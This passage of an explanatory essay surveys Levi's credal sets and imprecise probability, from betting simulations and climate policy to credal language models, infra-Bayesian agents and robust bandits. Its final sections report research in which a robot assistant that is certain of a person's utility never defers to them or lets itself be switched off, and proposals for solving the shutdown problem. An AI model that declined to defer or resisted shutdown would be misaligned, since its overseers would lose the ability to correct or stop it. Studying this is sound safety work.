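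Levi had a further reason for keeping conditionalization. Suppose a bet on urn C is called off if the ball is white. The agent can evaluate this bet before the draw, and the white case doesn't affect the evaluation because nothing would change hands. Levi thought ruling out that case should not change the evaluation either. On that view, the wide range after a black ball comes from uncertainty about the urn that the agent had all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns that an agent's range for one proposition leaves out part of its state of belief. Here, the 0.9 leaves out how each probability function connects winning with the colour of the ball.

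Levi admitted that this does not refute Kyburg, who was willing to give up other standard principles too. But it does show that Levi must accept an agent who can learn something relevant and become less definite, while Kyburg must accept one who becomes definite about the urn without a prior to support it.

The last row of the table is a more serious problem for Levi, since an agent that starts in total ignorance stays there whatever evidence it gets. Excluding priors of 0 and 1 isn't always enough to prevent this. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (2025) that a range from 0.1 to 0.9 will also stay fixed if the probability functions at its ends do not respond to the evidence.

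### The Ambiguity Dilemma

An agent that learns may still learn too slowly to choose well. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) tested this in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* by simulating bets on coins of unknown bias. They concluded that the wide credal sets that best represent an agent's ignorance also make it perform worse.

In each game, a player sees four tosses of a coin and may then bet on the fifth. A random number δ between 0 and 1 is the price of a bet on heads, which gains 1 − δ if it wins and loses δ if it doesn't. A bet on tails gains δ if it wins and loses 1 − δ if it doesn't, and a player who abstains gets 0. If p is the probability of heads, the expected payoffs are p − δ for heads and δ − p for tails, so a player who knew p would bet on heads whenever p was above δ. A test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and players remember every toss.

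The strict Bayesian player, nicknamed Stan, starts with a flat prior, which treats every bias of the coin as equally likely. After n tosses with k heads, Stan's probability for heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). In a follow-up paper, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) gave the imprecise players a credal set ranging from (k + 1)/(n + 100) to (k + 99)/(n + 100), which is 0.01 to 0.99 before any tosses. They ran 1,000 tests for each of five biases (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).

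The table shows the average number of games in which each player made each choice when the coin's probability of heads was 0.9. A player who knew the bias would bet on heads in about 900 games. The Optimist gives three quarters of the weight to an option's highest expected payoff and a quarter to its lowest. The MaxEnt player uses the probability in its range closest to 0.5.

| Player | Heads | Tails | Abstains |
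|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Optimist | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| MaxEnt | 835 | 165 | 0 |
| Maximin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

The original study tried nine decision rules for imprecise players. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, summarizes the results. Some imprecise players matched Stan at some coin biases but none beat it, and Stan was clearly ahead when the coin was strongly biased. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses. Cautious players missed early winnings that would have covered their later losses.

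Among the imprecise players in the follow-up, the Optimist earned the most and Maximin the least. This counts against Levi's security test, which makes the same choices as maximin in these games. When δ lies inside the agent's range, both bets and abstaining are E-admissible, and abstaining has the highest minimum. When δ lies outside the range, only one bet is E-admissible.

Peden and colleagues explain the Optimist's mistakes with an example. A coin with a 0.9 probability of heads has landed heads in eight of nine tosses, and δ is 0.7. Stan's probability for heads is 9/11, or about 0.82, so it correctly bets on heads. The Optimist's imprecise probability still ranges from 0.08 to 0.98, and it bets on tails. Replacing conditionalization with either of two other updating methods did not remove the disadvantage.

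The simulations do not isolate the effect of indeterminacy, because the players' priors also differ in weight. Each prior at the ends of the imprecise players' range carries as much weight as 100 earlier tosses, whereas Stan's carries as much weight as two. A strict Bayesian who started with one of the heavier priors would also learn slowly. A wide initial range does not by itself make an agent slow to learn. An agent whose credal set starts with the same range of 0.01 to 0.99 can learn quickly if the priors in it carry the weight of only two tosses. After eight heads in nine tosses, the range would be about 0.73 to 0.91, and betting on heads at a price of 0.7 would be favourable under every permissible function. This example does not show how such an agent would do over 1,000 games.

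Indeterminacy can also help when the outcome depends on what other agents do. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) simulated populations in which agents with different decision rules faced randomly generated problems and the worst-performing 10% of each generation died. Each expected utility maximizer used one probability function from a set, while the other agents used the whole set. When agents chose alone among five or seven options, the expected utility maximizers usually took over. In games that rewarded two agents for choosing the same action, the agents that took over always used maximin or minimized regret (the amount by which an option falls short of the best one available).

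Part of the reason was that agents using the same set of probabilities tended to choose alike. But expected utility maximizers rarely survived even when they all shared the same probability function, because they often coordinated on a worse outcome. None of the agents used Levi's rule, so these results support acting on sets of probabilities more than they support E-admissibility.

### Policy under deep uncertainty

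Decision makers face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. Climate policy is a common example. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for such problems. Lempert, Popper and Bankes described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

The analysts begin with candidate policies instead of a forecast. They simulate each policy under many combinations of assumptions, for example about economic growth and technology. They then look for the conditions in which a policy does badly, revise the policy to cope with them, and rerun the simulations. Decision makers do not have to agree on probabilities at the start. At the end, they can ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be for a different policy to be better.

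Like Levi, these analysts decline to settle on one probability function when they have no good basis for choosing it. But they look for a policy that does acceptably well across many possible futures, while Levi requires an option to be best under at least one permissible function. The two standards can conflict. In version 1 of the gambles, G1 and G2 can each fall $100 short of the best option, while refusing both falls at most $55 short. Minimizing the largest regret therefore means refusing both, which Levi forbids. Levi's critics have a stronger case in policy decisions than in casino bets, because a government can rarely toss a coin between two climate policies and abide by the result.

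Seamus Bradley defended sets of probabilities in a doctoral thesis, *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* (2012), but reached largely negative conclusions about climate decisions. Bradley doubted that the probabilities from climate models reflect the real chances of regional changes far in the future, and thought that such severe uncertainty makes decisions unavoidably difficult.

A credal set may not help much with a decision. Suppose a sea wall costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of flood damage, so it is worth building if the probability of a flood is above 0.1. If the permissible probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.3, building and not building are both E-admissible. The evidence does not settle whether to build, but the government still has to decide.

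Anthony DiGiovanni defends the same kind of indecision in *Should You Go With Your Best Guess?* (2025). He argues that if one action is better under some reasonable probabilities and worse under others, the agent has no grounds for calling it better overall. People who try to do the most good often say that, since they have to act, they should estimate the probabilities as well as they can and follow the estimate. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose does not make an arbitrary number any better supported.

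One reply to DiGiovanni uses a range of 0.45 to 0.65 for p, the probability that a pause in AI development would lower the risk of human extinction. Suppose a pause would either lower or raise the risk by the same amount, d. The expected reduction in risk is then (2p − 1)d, which runs from −0.1d to 0.3d. Pausing and not pausing are therefore both E-admissible, even though three quarters of the range favours a pause. Someone who uses the midpoint, 0.55, will support a pause.

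An agent can give some weight to that imbalance without adopting 0.55. In expectation, pausing could be worse than not pausing by at most 0.1d, while not pausing could be worse by up to 0.3d, so an agent that minimizes regret will support the pause. Levi would allow minimizing regret as a secondary standard. But a security test favours not pausing if the risk without a pause is known, since pausing might increase it. The case for a pause also depends on the ends of the range. If the range were 0.35 to 0.65, minimizing regret would favour neither option, and it may be as hard to justify 0.45 over 0.35 as to justify 0.55 over 0.54.

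A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses Elga's argument to dismiss the view that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action over another. Elga's conclusion gives this dismissal only limited support. It requires each agent to have a precise probability, but Elga says that people with the same evidence need not have the same one. One altruist could adopt 0.46 for the pause and another 0.64, and both would satisfy Elga's requirement while favouring opposite policies.

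## Credal sets in the design of AI agents

AI researchers have borrowed Levi's sets of probabilities more often than his rule for choosing. Most of their systems either compare ranges of probabilities or guard against the worst case.

### Predictors that can decline to answer

In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) compared two types of machine learner. A "Bayesian agent" keeps one probability distribution over the possible predictors, while a "Levi agent", named after Isaac Levi, keeps a set of such distributions and so produces a set of forecasts. Both could decline the cases they were least sure of. They did about equally well when those cases were chosen by total uncertainty. With measures that separate ignorance from randomness, the Levi agents did slightly better on some and poorly on others.

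Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, used the name for a simpler learner that keeps a set of candidate predictors without assigning them weights. One reason they give for omitting weights is that a uniform distribution looks the same whether the learner knows nothing or knows that all outcomes are equally likely. Levi made a similar complaint about precise priors. But they treat each predictor as a candidate for the true distribution, while Levi held that permissible probability functions are neither true nor false. Neither paper uses Levi's decision rule.

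More recent work applies credal sets to large language models, which generate text by giving a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. These probabilities can strongly favour one answer because the evidence supports it, or because training happened to settle on it. To try to tell these cases apart, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, leave the original model unchanged and train five adapters (small sets of extra weights) on different resamples of the same data, with different settings. The credal set contains the five resulting distributions and all their weighted averages. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest.

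The system chooses answers using a rule called interval dominance. It commits to an answer if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that the rule does not eliminate. For open-ended questions, the system generates likely answers and groups those that all five adapters classify as having the same meaning. It then adds the probability of the answers it did not generate to every group's upper bound, which makes it less likely to commit to a single answer.

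Interval dominance is less decisive than E-admissibility, which keeps only answers that are best under some permissible function. An invented example with two adapters shows the difference.

| Answer | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

If all that matters is giving the correct answer, A is best under both adapters and every average of them, so it is the only E-admissible answer. Interval dominance also keeps B, because B's upper probability of 0.40 exceeds A's lower probability of 0.38. Neither adapter prefers B, although in one illustration Manchingal and colleagues infer from a similar overlap that some adapter prefers the rival answer. Their rule has the advantage of needing only the two bounds for each answer. On multiple-choice questions, where the full distributions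 are available, a system using E-admissibility would commit to an answer at least as often as one using their rule. Nobody has tested whether the extra answers would be as accurate.

Manchingal and colleagues tested the system on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, it committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. On open-ended questions about a passage, it committed 31–48% of the time with the right passage and 4–8% when the researchers substituted the wrong one.

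Much of the accuracy comes from having five adapters. With the model Gemma, the credal system answered the 80% of passage questions it was most confident about and got 85.0% of them right, compared with 84.5% for a system that simply averaged the same adapters. The credal rule adds a way to decide when to answer without a tuned threshold. The adapters can still agree on a wrong answer, because all five share one underlying model and can share its errors.

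Other designers use maximin. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) build a credal set that is wider when the training data contain few cases like the current one. Their system then chooses the prediction with the lowest worst-case expected loss, counting only the part of each loss above a threshold. They intend it for uses such as medicine, where avoiding a rare disaster can matter more than doing well on average.

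### When the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want credal sets for a different reason. The best guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the agent gives some positive probability to the true environment. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that this assumption is unrealistic because the agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that includes its own hardware and other agents as complex as itself.

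Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and starts with a flat prior, like Stan in the betting simulations. The coin actually lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, with each run twice as long as the last. By the end of each run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not appear in the next run. More data does not fix this, because no hypothesis about a fixed bias resembles the true pattern.

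Other agents create the same problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If one player uses a strategy outside the class, the other's assumption is false.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses this problem by letting a single hypothesis be a credal set. A hypothesis can specify that every even-numbered toss lands heads and leave the other tosses open. It can be correct about the even-numbered tosses even if the full pattern is too complex for the agent to represent. The agent judges each policy by its worst case over the set.

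Gelb illustrates this with a game against a powerful predictor called Omega. There are two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega chooses which question to ask, and the player may bet yes, bet no or decline. A correct bet gains $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian player who thinks that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents by betting. But Omega can foresee the player's bets. The player would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so the other three quarters of the time Omega can ask a question the player would get wrong. The player then loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian player allows for every way Omega's choice might be related to the answers. Any plan for betting loses money in the worst case, so this player declines.

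Levi's rule gives the opposite result for the same credal set. Under any one probability function in the set, the expected gains from betting yes and betting no on Omega's question add up to 10 cents. At least one bet therefore has an expected gain of at least 5 cents, and declining is never best, just as refusing both gambles was never best in version 1 of Levi's example. Declining becomes E-admissible if the agent also permits functions on which Omega's choice depends on the player's own bets. Choosing the bet by a coin toss would also gain 5 cents on average, if Omega cannot predict the coin.

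### How infra-Bayesian agents update

The full theory uses something more general than a credal set. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe it as a set of evaluators, each of which assigns a policy with payoff f the value

a(f) = λE[f] + b.

Here E[f] is the expected payoff under one probability function, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount. The policy's overall value is the lowest value that any evaluator in the set assigns it. If λ is 1 and b is 0 for every evaluator, this rule is maximin over an ordinary set of probability functions.

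The scale factor and b matter when the agent learns something. Conditionalizing each member of a credal set discards the possibilities that the evidence rules out. The infra-Bayesian update instead adds the expected payoff from those possibilities to b, and multiplies the scale factor by the probability that the function gave the evidence. A final step rescales the whole set without changing the ranking of policies.

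The urn bet that caused trouble for maximin, in which the agent gains $10 or loses $30, shows the effect. Let c, the probability that the ball came from urn C, again range from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose the agent plans to take the bet whether the ball is black or white. Black balls contribute 12c − 3 dollars to the plan's expected value and white balls contribute 9 − 12c dollars, so the total is $6 for every value of c.

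After the agent sees a black ball, the update puts the contribution from white into b. Taking the bet is then worth (12c − 3) + (9 − 12c) = $6 for every value of c. Refusing is worth only 9 − 12c, which falls to −$0.60 when c is 0.8. The agent therefore takes the bet, which a maximin agent that conditionalized would refuse, and it has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the ball.

The infra-Bayesian agent can therefore stick to its plan, which Levi's agent had no clear way of doing. But its evaluation depends on what it would have done if the ball had been white, although that can no longer happen. The amount b also depends on payoffs, so the agent's state after learning mixes belief with value. Levi kept belief and value separate, and his requirement of confirmational conditionalization rules out such an update.

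### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on bandit problems. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees only the result of the one it picks. With a single evaluator, their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as the theory predicts.

In the next experiment, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, perhaps because of an adversary, so past results did not help predict later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second arm, because that arm's worst case is 0.4 and the first arm's is 0.3. Levi's rule permits both arms, since either can be better within these ranges, and only a secondary test such as security selects the second.

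Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these combinations favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues concede that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also select the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, which a strict Bayesian would accept.

A harder problem, the trap bandit, had one arm that paid 1 with probability 0.7 and another that paid 1 with probability 0.3. The agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm paid more, but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected payoff.

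| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior suffered, but it did no better than the Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, it missed nearly all the extra reward available from the better arm because it was cautious.

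The wrong prior was also wrong by a large margin. The regret figures imply that the trap went off about once in every 100 pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. If r is the probability that the world is risky, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10r, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. A Bayesian that had identified the higher-reward arm would therefore avoid it whenever r was above roughly 4%. The experiment did not include a Bayesian with a moderate prior, such as 10% or 50%.

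Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it was given the accuracy and all the payoffs in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

### Learning what an adversary can do

The agent in the experiment with two ranges knew those ranges from the start. Kosoy and Pathak study a learner that must learn such limits from experience, in a game they call a robust bandit. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. Before play begins, an adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis from a known class. In each round, the learner chooses an arm, and the adversary chooses any distribution from that arm's credal set. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives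 a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

An arm's value is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. Let V* be the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret after T rounds is

TV* − (expected total reward).

This compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do, which is a modest standard. If the first arm's range is 0.3–0.7 and the second's is 0.4–0.8, V* is 0.4, so a learner that always takes the second arm has no regret, even if the first arm would have yielded 0.7 in every round.

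Kosoy and Pathak prove that an efficient learner exists for a class of linear problems. Arms and outcomes are points in balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome with a set of linear equations. A technical condition prevents the solutions of these equations from merely grazing the edge of the outcome ball. The learner's computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds, T, and its regret grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret of exactly √T would average 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this limit was already known.

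A simpler version of the algorithm, with regret of order T^(2/3), shows how the learning works. The learner starts with a narrow guess about the average outcomes that the adversary can produce. It plays one arm for a block of rounds and widens the guess if the average outcome falls outside it. It first tries arms for which the guess allows no outcome, and then plays the arm with the best worst case under the guess. A guess that is too narrow makes arms look better than they are, so the learner tries them and discovers its mistake.

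Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for any of them would also give efficient methods for a large family of difficult problems. They present the work as a small step towards the learning theory that alignment needs.

Research on robust bandits credits Levi with the term "credal set" but uses it differently. In a robust bandit, one credal set is correct, and the learner can be wrong about which one it is. Levi's credal set represents the agent's own judgement about which probabilities it may use.

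### People who cannot rank their options

Levi also allowed an agent to have several permissible utility functions, an idea relevant to AI systems that learn what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a game between a person and a robot assistant. The robot tries to maximize the person's utility, which it must learn from the person's choices. It can carry out a new plan, leave things as they are, or defer to the person, who then allows the plan or switches the robot off.

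If the person always chooses what is best for them, deferring is never worse for the robot than acting alone. Deferring can be worse if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of their utility. Suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 to the person and the status quo is worth 8, and that the person will choose correctly 90% of the time. Acting immediately yields 10, while deferring yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so the robot never defers. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred either, whereas robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

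Benavoli and colleagues then consider a rational person who has two utility functions and no fixed way of weighing them. If plan x is better by one and plan y by the other, the person cannot rank them. Companies often train language models on data in which people must choose the better of two answers. A person forced to choose may pick x one day and y the next because they weigh the two utilities differently each time. To the robot, this looks like the person is making mistakes, so a robot that models no uncertainty will again refuse to defer.

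The proposed remedy is to let people report that they cannot compare two options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions. By the proposal's standards, deferring to a rational person is then never worse than acting alone. This makes deferring permissible, but it does not guarantee that the robot will defer, because other actions may be permissible too.

The person in this argument closely resembles an agent with Levi's indeterminate utilities, and one of the two choice rules that Benavoli and colleagues consider is a form of E-admissibility. They cite later work by Seidenfeld and others for the rule and do not discuss Levi. Their version permits an option only if it is best under one of the listed utility functions. Levi would also permit an option that is best under an average of them, like the phased withdrawal that George and Tony might accept. Each listed function also combines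 the person's beliefs and values, which Levi represented separately.

A deeper difference is that the robot itself is a strict Bayesian, with a single prior over the person's utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues defend this by arguing that a learner can use precise probabilities to learn about someone else's incomplete preferences. That is true, but Levi's question about what justifies a precise prior also applies to the robot's.

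In the same paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution to the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. One approach is to give the robot a bonus for obeying the person's instruction about shutdown. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying, so the bonus must grow without limit as the robot takes on more tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, leaving the robot no reason to do its work well. Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot compare actions by obedience first, and by usefulness only when they are equally obedient. This part of their argument assumes that the person has a single utility function for the task, so it does not depend on incomplete preferences. They leave open how to build this priority into a real system.
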